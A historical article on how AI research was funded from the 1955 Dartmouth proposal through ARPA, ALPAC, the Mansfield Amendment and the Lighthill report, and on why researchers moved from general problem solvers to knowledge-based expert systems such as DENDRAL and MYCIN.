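# AI Research Funding, the Decline of General-Intelligence Work after the 1980s, and the Effect on Safety Research

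## What general-intelligence research was and who paid for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that aims to build systems with the abilities people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. The researchers who founded the field in the 1950s wanted machines with all of these abilities, but by the 1990s most funded work aimed to build systems that did one job well. The change came partly from funders' demands and partly from researchers' own judgement about what was feasible. It also matters to the history of AI safety, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm. Once most researchers had stopped trying to build general machines, they had less reason to ask what such machines might do, though safety research would not necessarily have come sooner otherwise.

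General-intelligence research is work whose stated goal is a machine that can handle the whole range of tasks people can. Narrow AI consists of systems for one task or domain, such as configuring computers or transcribing speech. The distinction is based on the builders' goals. No program of the early decades came near the general goal, and a narrow program could easily outperform a general one in the narrow program's own domain.

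### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) is the classic statement of the goal of general intelligence. Written in August 1955, it requested funding for a "2 month, 10 man study" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky held a junior fellowship at Harvard. The other two proposers worked in industry. Nathaniel Rochester managed research at IBM, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

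The proposal rested on a conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and all other parts of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. If this is true, then whatever people do by thinking, on any subject, someone can eventually write as a program, and the work of AI is to find the descriptions. The four men conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines already available.

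Their seven topics for the summer included better ways to program computers and a theory of how much calculation a problem requires. They also wanted to know how a machine could use language, form abstractions and think creatively, and they guessed that creativity might involve randomness guided by intuition. Another topic was "neuron nets", or how to arrange simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts. Another was self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. None of the topics concerned how people would control such a machine. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these problems in one summer.

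McCarthy took the idea to the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, reports that the foundation's officers were sceptical at first and that one of them, Robert Morison, pushed for a wider range of participants. The foundation then granted $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, and companies paid for their own employees. Philanthropy and industry funded the field's launch but did not sustain it. IBM hired McCarthy for a time after the 1956 workshop but then lost interest, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

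### A general program and a narrow one

Two of the workshop's participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, arrived with a working program, the Logic Theorist, which they had written with Clifford Shaw. Newell was a mathematician and Shaw a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force had set up. Simon was a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom's (1992) review of Newell's career, points out that all of the program's methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic. Newell, Simon and Shaw chose to look for one program that would work in many subjects instead of writing a similar one for each, and in 1957 they began the General Problem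 Solver (GPS).

GPS works on any problem that a programmer can describe as a current state, a goal and a set of operators, which are actions that change one state into another. The program compares the current state with the goal and selects the operator that best reduces the most important difference. If it can apply the operator at once, it does so and compares again. If not, it treats the obstacle as a smaller problem and runs the same procedure on that. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. The traveller cannot board a plane yet because he is not at the airport and has no ticket. Getting to the airport and buying a ticket become subgoals, and the process continues until it reaches a step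 the traveller can take immediately, such as walking to the door. Newell and Simon named the method means-ends analysis. They based it on recordings of volunteers who thought aloud as they solved logic problems and chose steps in much this way.

GPS is said to be general because it separates the machinery for solving problems from the description of any particular problem, so a programmer can change the description without changing the machinery. In a puzzle where letters stand for digits, for instance, the states are partial assignments of digits to letters, and the operators assign another digit or test whether a column adds up. Because of this separation, Newell later described GPS as the first program with pretensions to generality.

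GPS's method was general only in a limited sense, because a person still had to decide which features of a situation to include and which operators to allow. GPS could not make that decision, which is often the hard part of a problem. The letter puzzle, for example, becomes easier once the description includes the digits carried from column to column. GPS's subroutines also had no information about the wider problem and tended to work further and further into whatever subgoal they had reached.

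Slagle's *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* described SAINT, a narrower program from the same period that solved first-year university integration problems. Like GPS, it relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but can fail, and it borrowed many of them from students. Slagle gave it 54 problems from final examinations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it solved 52, in an average of two minutes each. SAINT could do little outside calculus, but its score made its skill at calculus easy to see. GPS had no comparable score because it was interesting for the variety of problems that one procedure could handle, which no examination measured.

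### Military money before 1962

All AI researchers needed computers, and in the 1950s the government nearly always paid for them. The National Research Council estimates that the government provided roughly three-quarters of the funding for US computing between 1945 and 1960, mainly because of the Cold War. The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist through RAND, and also paid for the computer it ran on. The Air Force and Navy funded most of the work on the General Problem Solver (GPS).

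The funding was modest and informally arranged. In September 1957, McCarthy and Minsky started an Artificial Intelligence Project at MIT under a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who directed a military-funded laboratory there. McCarthy recalled that they received a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they agreed to help supervise six mathematics students whom the laboratory had promised to support.

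### ARPA in the 1960s

The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a US Defense Department research agency that later became DARPA, opened a computing office. Its head was J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taught at MIT and came from a military contractor. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together closely, and he justified AI to the Defense Department as a key to better command-and-control systems, which officers use to direct forces in the field. The National Research Council reports that ARPA provided most of the US support for AI from then until the 1990s.

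Most of that money went to a few places. MIT and Carnegie were the first centres. Stanford became the third after McCarthy moved there in 1963 to found a laboratory, and a larger ARPA allocation in 1965 let it start five major team projects. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation, followed in 1966 and soon began Shakey, a robot that required research on planning, language and vision together. Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Haigh ranks Carnegie well behind MIT and Stanford at first, and dates its substantial ARPA funding to the 1970s. Newell, who worked at Carnegie, remembered the change as larger than anything he and his colleagues had imagined.

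ARPA awarded this money without formal competitive review and did not require laboratories to commit to specific deliverables, an arrangement few public agencies would now allow. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of a later DARPA programme, describes an office with a director, a few programme managers and one or two secretaries. The office could approve a proposal in weeks or even days, while other agencies took months or years. According to a passage from the book quoted by the Good Science Project, a manager might telephone a researcher and ask whether he would like to do a project for ARPA. At least three of the favoured centres had generous contracts that came up for renewal only every three years. Newell said that his group told ARPA its plans in general terms, and that once the funds arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

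Project MAC, at MIT, shows how this worked. Its main purpose was time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but it also housed Minsky's AI group. About a third of its annual budget of $2.3 million went to AI. That was roughly $770,000 a year, a hundred times the Rockefeller grant, and ARPA attached few specific objectives to it. Licklider had helped a former MIT colleague, Robert Fano, develop the proposal. He then apparently reviewed it alone and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. After leaving ARPA, he worked at IBM, then returned to MIT and took charge of the project.

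Nobody can say how much of ARPA's spending went to general-intelligence research in the strict sense, because Licklider did not divide his budget that way. He counted problem solving, language processing, pattern recognition, theorem proving, robots and even some computer graphics as AI. Because the categories were so loose, the laboratories could choose their own goals. McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could do research with no immediate application and follow a problem from one subject into another without asking permission. General-intelligence research was therefore secure in the 1960s even though it had no budget of its own. But it depended on the freedom that came with the money, which a funder could take away without reducing total funding.

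Opinions differ on how well the system worked. By their own accounts, ARPA's managers compared projects constantly and were ruthless in dropping weak ones, but they answered to hardly anyone outside the agency. Roland and Shiman describe critics' objections that a few universities got most of the money, that others never had the chance to catch up, and that an agency that recruited from among the people it funded was unlikely to hear from anyone who saw the field differently. They also found little complaint of favouritism, even from computer scientists outside this group, most of whom thought the results worth the money. The strongest results came in time-sharing, graphics and networks. AI was slower to produce results, and ARPA kept funding it largely on faith.

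### Why the field was exposed

Military funding was common in American research. Defence agencies supplied about 80 per cent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, and much of American computing developed with their support. Haigh gives three reasons why AI was more vulnerable than neighbouring fields to a change of mind in Washington. First, a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, so a decision about two or three contracts could affect much of the field. Second, the research needed large, expensive computers, so laboratories could not carry on cheaply until they found a new sponsor. Third, and perhaps most important in his view, AI produced no technology with clear commercial potential in its first few decades, so it attracted few other sponsors. IBM's loss of interest around 1960 fits this explanation.

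Haigh argues that under these conditions, the health of the field depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Its leaders therefore made bold forecasts, which sponsors could later use to judge them.

Historians usually divide what followed into two AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply, with the first lasting from about 1974 to 1980 and the second beginning in 1987. They generally accept the second, but Haigh and others dispute whether the first affected the whole field or only its best-known laboratories.

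## Demands for practical results, 1966 to 1980

From the mid-1960s, funders of AI research began to ask what it was useful for. They did so separately and for different reasons, from poor translation programs to anger over the Vietnam War, and in some cases funding increased. But researchers increasingly had to name a use for their work, which is hard to do for a program meant to handle any task.

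### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation attracted military funding early. In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge what the money had achieved. Its sponsors were the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the seven-member committee, which included linguists, two machine translation researchers and one AI researcher.

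In its 1966 report, the committee was very sceptical about the translation programs of the time and thought the subject needed more basic research on language and computers. It also recommended better reference works and other practical help for human translators, as well as better ways to measure the quality and cost of a translation. American funding for machine translation then largely ended.

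The cut affected only machine translation, and the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie kept their ARPA money. But machine translation, like AI research, had depended on a few government sponsors, and one unfavourable review was enough to end their support.

### The Mansfield Amendment

ARPA then tightened its management of AI research. Lawrence Roberts became head of its computing office in 1969 and gave AI a formal programme, divided into subprogrammes with their own budget lines. Officials now had to justify AI specifically to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress. According to the National Research Council, funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", but the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results, and researchers began to feel constrained.

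Congress added a legal requirement the same year through the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield. The amendment allowed the Defense Department to support basic research only if the work had "direct and apparent" utility to specific military functions. It was a response to many Americans' objections to the Vietnam War and to the military's influence over university science.

Histories disagree about when Congress restricted military research funding. Haigh writes that a 1973 law prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs, and he links it to the agency's change of name to DARPA. The National Research Council places the amendment in the defence authorisation act for 1970, Public Law 91-121, of 19 November 1969. The earlier date is better supported, because Haigh does not identify a statute. On the Council's account, the restriction applied to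 the whole Defense Department and came more than three years before the British report that many accounts treat as the start of AI's troubles.

Some military support for basic research fell quickly, and several of the department's computer science programmes moved to the NSF. Most AI work stayed with the department, but Roberts and his successors had to justify it by its immediate military use. Some members of Congress questioned why the department was paying for programs that played chess and draughts. Researchers used such games to study search and planning in general, but under the amendment this was no longer a sufficient reason to fund them.

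### Lighthill and the Edinburgh laboratory

In Britain, AI funding came from the Science Research Council, a civilian body that funded university science. The country's most important AI centre was at Edinburgh University, where Donald Michie became director of a new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. The psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins joined in 1967, hoping to use computers to study the brain. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how, after Gregory left in 1970, those who remained quarrelled over who should take over his administrative work and who could use the computers. Meanwhile, Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, were both pressing the council to buy them expensive American computers.

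The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an opinion. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow and had no experience of AI. He spent about two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey the next year with four replies, in a volume now usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

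Officially, Flowers wanted an independent view to help the council deal with a growing number of grant applications. Haigh says the specific intent was to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. *What is science for?* (Agar 2020), which draws on Lighthill's private papers, concludes more cautiously that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. It also finds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he may have needed little steering.

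Other evidence makes Haigh's reading plausible. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, points out that the council already had an official review from its own computing committee, which had singled out machine intelligence for more support. Flowers read that review in draft and then commissioned Lighthill personally. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that his report had created an atmosphere in which Edinburgh's AI work could proceed well "while Michie moved to the sidelines". The letter shows that Lighthill approved of this result ten years later, but it does not prove that Flowers had asked him to bring it about.

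### What Lighthill concluded

Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. A stood for advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people in specific tasks such as reading printed characters or assembling products. C stood for computer-based studies of the central nervous system, in which researchers use programs to test theories about brains and behaviour. He put category B, for "bridge" and also for "building robots", between them. It covered programs and machines that imitate human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving common-sense problems, without doing a useful job or explaining how people do these things.

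Most general-intelligence research belonged in category B, and Lighthill thought the case for AI as a single field depended on that category. Automation was closer to engineering, and brain research to biology and psychology, than either was to the other. If category B did not connect them, there was no reason to fund all three together.

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program looks for a solution by trying sequences of r steps, with n choices at each step, there are n<sup>r</sup> possible sequences. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time, so better hardware helps little. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, can reduce the search, but Lighthill argued that the effective ones came from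 people's detailed knowledge of a particular subject.

He found the same pattern in the programs he reviewed. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that works out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, did well because its builders had given it extensive knowledge of chemistry. Chess programs had reached the level of an experienced amateur at an English county club, and they relied on a human-written formula for judging positions. Machine translation, which he called the most notorious disappointment, seemed unlikely to improve. Programs could handle language only if they had detailed knowledge of the subject, so a translator that worked on any text would need such knowledge of every subject.

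The hardest case for Lighthill was a program that Terry Winograd had written at MIT. It could hold a conversation in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table, move them when instructed and ask about ambiguous instructions. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had revived their optimism about the field as a whole. He praised it at length but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a tiny world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider world.

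Lighthill concluded that the record was "wholly discouraging about general-purpose programs" and that the goal of building one "seems as remote as ever". He expected that over the next 25 years automation would merge with engineering, and brain modelling with psychology and neurobiology, while the work in between would lose prestige and then funding.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, thought B should stand for "basic". In his reply in the *Lighthill Report*, he argued that this work had its own aim, to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are economical or used by any animal. He also thought ideas flowed in the opposite direction to the one Lighthill described. For example, programming languages for handling lists of symbols had come almost entirely from basic AI and then proved useful to others. But he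 judged much of the British work to be about seven years behind the main American laboratories and advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million.

Michie objected that robots were test equipment, not the purpose of the research. Aircraft engineers use wind tunnels, he wrote, but the link between aircraft and birds is aerodynamics, a theory that applies to both, and not the building of wind tunnels. AI researchers were looking for a comparable theory of intelligence, though he admitted it was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their views, and he renewed his request for an American computer.

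The other two replies favoured Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed set of activities and thought the council should neither favour nor penalise work for carrying that label. Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague, agreed that AI was justified mainly by what it could reveal about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for that study. But he had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of category B, because he thought many human skills, from proving theorems to reading bad handwriting, depend on a common ability to combine a wide range of knowledge at once.

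John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, replied separately in a 1974 journal article, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He wrote that Lighthill's categories left out what should be the field's main scientific work, studying problem solving independently of applications and of living brains. He argued that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver, and that chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But he also criticised colleagues who had invented general schemes, such as the General Problem Solver, and then published forecasts that failed. He expected one such scheme to prove adequate eventually and asked inventors to be more guarded in the meantime.

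Both sides accepted that the successful programs of 1972 contained a lot of specialised knowledge, but they disagreed about whether the programs also contained anything general. Sutherland thought that the methods for combining knowledge and applying it at the right moment would carry over from one subject to another. Lighthill saw no sign of this. Existing programs could not settle the question, because the lack of general methods after 25 years could mean either that none existed or that they were very hard to find. McCarthy made this point in a televised debate in 1973, noting that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. He later recalled that Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too.

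### What Britain cut

Michie dates the end of Edinburgh's robot project, FREDDY, to February 1973, before the council had published the survey. He writes that funding collapsed and trained researchers had to look for work, which most of them found abroad. Michie had lost his own project and was hardly neutral, but Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, also reports that British money for basic AI research quickly disappeared. Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers in May 1973 to protest. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974. The council did not back another major AI effort until after a review meeting in 1982, which led to AI's inclusion in the government's Alvey computing programme. Even then, according to Michie, officials avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and called the work "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

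Lighthill remembered the same years differently, telling the council's chairman in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. Some research did continue there, and an official review that year recommended a significant upgrade of its staff and facilities. The accounts differ partly because Michie was describing the loss of a broad programme that combined robots, psychology and computing, which Lighthill had wanted to break up.

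Michie also compared the British procedure with that of ALPAC, the American committee of 1966. ALPAC's chairman and members knew the subject technically, so researchers who disliked the result could believe that competent people had considered it. British officials had relied on one outsider. But an outsider was less likely to protect the field than a panel drawn from AI laboratories, which would have had a stake in it.

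### The American Study Group and Heilmeier

The National Research Council reports that Lighthill's criticisms led the US Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel included some of the field's major researchers, who raised some of the same doubts. Their work informed George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA who was then a senior defence research official and later DARPA's director.

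DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a defined mission. This hurt SRI, which had committed heavily to robotics. Some results of its work on the robot Shakey lasted, but they were not what DARPA now wanted. This is one of the clearest American cases of a funder demanding practical results from a project that combined many abilities in one machine.

The British Lighthill report's influence on American funding is uncertain. Saul Amarel, a leading American AI researcher, said "it didn't affect this country". Roberts's budget lines and the Mansfield Amendment were already pushing DARPA in the same direction, so the report may have given American officials an argument for changes they would have made anyway.

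The size of the American cuts is also disputed. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered contracts worth two million dollars a year being "cut to almost nothing". Moravec partly blamed the researchers. He said they had promised DARPA too much, and when they fell short, they felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work on DENDRAL at Stanford, called the change the "end of Eden and the beginning of the real world".

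These memories are hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's finding that the three main universities kept most of their money. But that finding covers the years after Roberts took over in 1969, and contracts may have shrunk later. DARPA could also have moved money from robotics to other AI work, so that robotics laboratories lost large projects while the agency's total spending on AI held steady. Feigenbaum's remark fits either account, since a laboratory can lose its freedom and keep its budget.

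### The Speech Understanding Research programme

DARPA's largest test of the new approach was a programme to build a computer that understood continuous speech. Roberts started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. Pierce thought the goal was impossible and had written in 1969 of the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who believed in it.

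Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider, proposed a much easier goal, a system that could recognise 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year programme. The annual sum was about four times what AI had received from Project MAC in the 1960s, and it was tied to a definite target.

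The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon University (formerly the Carnegie Institute of Technology), SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation (SDC) and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY, and BBN demonstrated HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). Nobody ever tested the system that SRI and SDC had built together.

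HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. This is uncertain because DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed at the start how to measure performance. They had specified the vocabulary size and the conditions, but this left open which sentences to use and what counted as understanding one. Researchers and DARPA officials argued about how the agency had handled the tests, and some on both sides concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the planned second phase.

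Licklider believed that the speech programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". If he was right, the researchers had to impress their sponsor as well as reach the agreed target. Others saw the episode as a warning against imposing short-term goals on a young field. DARPA drew a different lesson and fixed the tests in advance for its later speech programmes.

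The money also produced methods that might work on other problems, but the target gave no credit for this because it compared the systems only on word recognition. In a later version of HEARSAY, separate parts of the program, each with its own kind of knowledge, worked together by reading and writing in a shared store called a blackboard. AI researchers regarded this as a significant advance in how to organise a program, and it was not specific to speech. DRAGON, HARPY's predecessor at Carnegie Mellon, relied instead on statistics, and companies including IBM continued that approach after DARPA had stopped.

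### Whether this was an AI winter

Haigh's main evidence against a first AI winter across the whole field is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's survey appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had about 3,500, which means it grew roughly 23 per cent a year during what were supposedly the worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

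Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer, which counts words in a large collection of printed books, and found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period people usually remember as a golden age. An international AI conference in 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people, and American researchers founded a national association for AI in 1979. Haigh suspects that the idea of a winter comes from the leaders of a few famous laboratories, because they were the most likely to give speeches and write memoirs.

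The rise in SIGART membership is good evidence of growing interest in AI but much weaker evidence about funding. Anyone in the ACM who was interested in AI could join, and a student or a company programmer counted the same as the head of a laboratory. Membership could therefore rise while research money stayed flat or fell, leaving less money per member. The figures also come from an American society, so they are not evidence against Michie's account of what happened in Britain. Counts of a phrase in print have a further weakness, since a book attacking AI adds as much to the total as a book promoting it, and critics published several in these years.

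The case for a winter also has gaps, because it rests largely on the recollections of people who lost funding or freedom, and on individual projects such as FREDDY, Shakey and the speech programme. These show real losses at leading centres but not a decline across American AI. A yearly record of DARPA's spending at each laboratory would be better evidence than memoirs or membership lists. On present evidence, "winter" fairly describes basic AI research in Britain and some American projects, but not the American field as a whole.

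General-intelligence research had depended on long contracts with few conditions, which only a handful of laboratories had ever received, so those laboratories matter more to its history than the totals for the whole field. Much of the growth Haigh describes took place elsewhere. A few years later, SIGART's bulletin divided American AI into a few prominent sites, many smaller ones, and a scattered group of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to their work. People in that last group had their own problems to solve and little reason to build a machine that could solve all problems. AI could therefore gain members quickly while general-intelligence research declined, although SIGART's figures do not record what its members were working on.

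## Why researchers turned from general programs to specialised ones

Some AI researchers began to give up on general programs before funders pressed them to. By 1968, a year before the Mansfield Amendment, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford was arguing that programs became more powerful as they became less general. He reasoned that general programs had to search through too many possibilities, and that methods for shortening the search usually worked in only one subject.

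### The combinatorial explosion

Most early AI programs solved problems by search, so they faced the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill later described. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about three million years to check them all.

The total falls sharply if the program can rule out most choices at each step. With two choices instead of ten, there are 2<sup>20</sup> sequences, or about a million, and the same computer finishes in a second. But, as Lighthill also argued, such shortcuts usually depend on knowledge of a particular subject, which a general program lacks.

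In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher. He illustrated the value of knowledge with a puzzle of John McCarthy's. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chequerboard. Trying arrangements one by one is hopeless, especially on a larger board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. These two facts make the search unnecessary, but nobody in 1973 knew how to write a program that could find such facts itself.

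Theoretical computer science soon gave a more formal reason for pessimism. In 1971 and 1972 Stephen Cook and Richard Karp showed that many familiar problems are NP-complete. Solutions to these problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A fast method for any one of these problems would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. One NP-complete problem is deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, which matters for programs that reason or plan. Theorists proved in the 1980s that another is deciding whether a line drawing could depict a solid object with flat faces.

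NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases that people care about may be much easier. Michie reported that the lines at one kind of junction in a line drawing could be labelled in about 125,000 ways, but only about 70 of these could occur in a picture of real objects. A program with this information could interpret many drawings quickly. The theory therefore made a fast method for every case look very unlikely, but it did not rule out useful programs. The theory also came too late to explain Feigenbaum's change of direction.

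### A smaller world

One way to limit the search was to limit the world the program dealt with. At MIT, Marvin Minsky supervised a generation of researchers who worked on "microworlds", simplified settings with few objects and few actions. The best known was the table of coloured blocks in SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's conversational program, which had impressed Lighthill.

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how Winograd's program worked. Winograd wrote a subroutine for each verb, so that the program could connect a sentence directly to objects and actions in its simulated world. It could work out whether any block was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever supported it. If a pronoun was ambiguous, the program had only a few blocks to choose from.

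Outside a world of blocks, pronouns can be much harder to interpret. Michie repeated an example of Winograd's in which a city council refuses some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the council, but would take it to mean the women if the reason were that "they advocated revolution". The grammar is the same in both cases, so readers rely on knowledge of councils, demonstrations and politics, which Winograd could not supply by adding a few more blocks to his program's world.

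Researchers had hoped that SHRDLU's techniques would lead to more general language programs, but they did not. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable even on its own subject. He left AI to study software design and how people use computers. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, cites Danny Hillis's recollection of a similar disappointment at MIT's laboratory. The field seemed to be growing explosively when Hillis first visited as a student in 1974, but by the time he joined a few years later, the laboratory's methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

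### More knowledge

Feigenbaum's group at Stanford worked on a real problem and gave its program expert knowledge of it. Feigenbaum had begun DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill judged a success, in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, a recent philosophy graduate. The program's main evidence about a molecule came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart with a beam of electrons and records the masses of the pieces. According to the National Research Council, an early grant came from NASA, which expected to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets, and DARPA also supported the work. The prospect of practical uses therefore helped to attract funding for specialised research from the start.

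DENDRAL was originally as general as its builders could make it within chemistry. One part of the program generated every plausible structure for a given chemical formula. Another predicted the spectrum each structure would produce and compared it with the real one. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg explained that this failed on larger molecules because the program generated too many candidates and each test took too much computing. They tried applying the general theory of mass spectrometry earlier, to partly built structures, but this was still too slow. The theory was also most informative about the ends of a molecule, but the program built its structures from the centre outwards.

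They had more success with a "planner", which used special rules for each chemical family to narrow the search before it began. The rule for ketones shows how a program of this kind reaches a conclusion. In a ketone, a carbon atom with an oxygen atom attached joins two chains. The carbon and oxygen together weigh 28 units. The molecule often breaks on one side or the other of this pair, which leaves one chain with the pair still attached. The two possible fragments together weigh 28 units more than the whole molecule, because the pair counts twice. The rule therefore has four conditions:

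- Two peaks in the spectrum have masses that add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28.
- There is a high peak 28 units below one of them.
- There is also a high peak 28 units below the other.
- At least one of the original two peaks is high.

If all four conditions hold, the planner marks the molecule as a possible ketone. The ketone 3-hexanone, for example, has a mass of 100. Its spectrum has peaks at 57 and 71, which add up to 128, and others at 29 and 43. The planner can then treat the carbon and oxygen as a fixed unit and search for chains with masses of 29 and 43. Of the 91 possible structures with the same formula as 3-hexanone, DENDRAL generated only the correct one after the planner had applied its rules.

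For another family, the amines, Feigenbaum and his colleagues estimated that specialised methods were up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general ones. They quoted Allen Newell, co-author of the General Problem Solver, who had written in 1969 of "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". Newell's agreement matters because he had spent a decade on general methods. He explained that each extra condition in a problem helps a program find the answer, and a method that must work on many problems can assume fewer conditions.

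Some of DENDRAL's success, however, came from better evidence rather than from its rules. The largest amine the group tested had more than 14 million possible structures, and rules applied to the mass spectrum alone still left about 1.3 million. The program reached a single answer only when it also had data from a second instrument, which showed how many groups of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms the molecule contained. This extra data would have helped a general program too.

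### Why the rules did not transfer

The ketone rule works because a carbon atom and an oxygen atom together weigh 28 units. That number doesn't help diagnose a disease, or even identify every other kind of molecule. When the DENDRAL group moved from ketones to amines, it found extending the old techniques "grossly inadequate". Amines contain nitrogen, which forms more bonds than oxygen and so allows many more structures. The group had to design new rules for amines.

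MYCIN, which another Stanford team developed between 1972 and 1980, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Its builders kept the medical rules separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that applies them. The engine started from a possible conclusion, found rules that could support it, and checked whether their conditions were met. It used further rules to do this where it could, and prompted the doctor for facts it could not infer, such as laboratory results. Removing the medical rules left EMYCIN, or "Empty MYCIN", an engine to which other builders could add rules for a different subject.

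Like the General Problem Solver, EMYCIN separated a general procedure from the description of a particular problem. But it could do nothing useful until someone supplied the rules, which was most of the work. In the usual method, as Haigh describes it, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote draft rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a program with a few hundred good rules could match a highly skilled professional, but each new profession needed its own set of rules.

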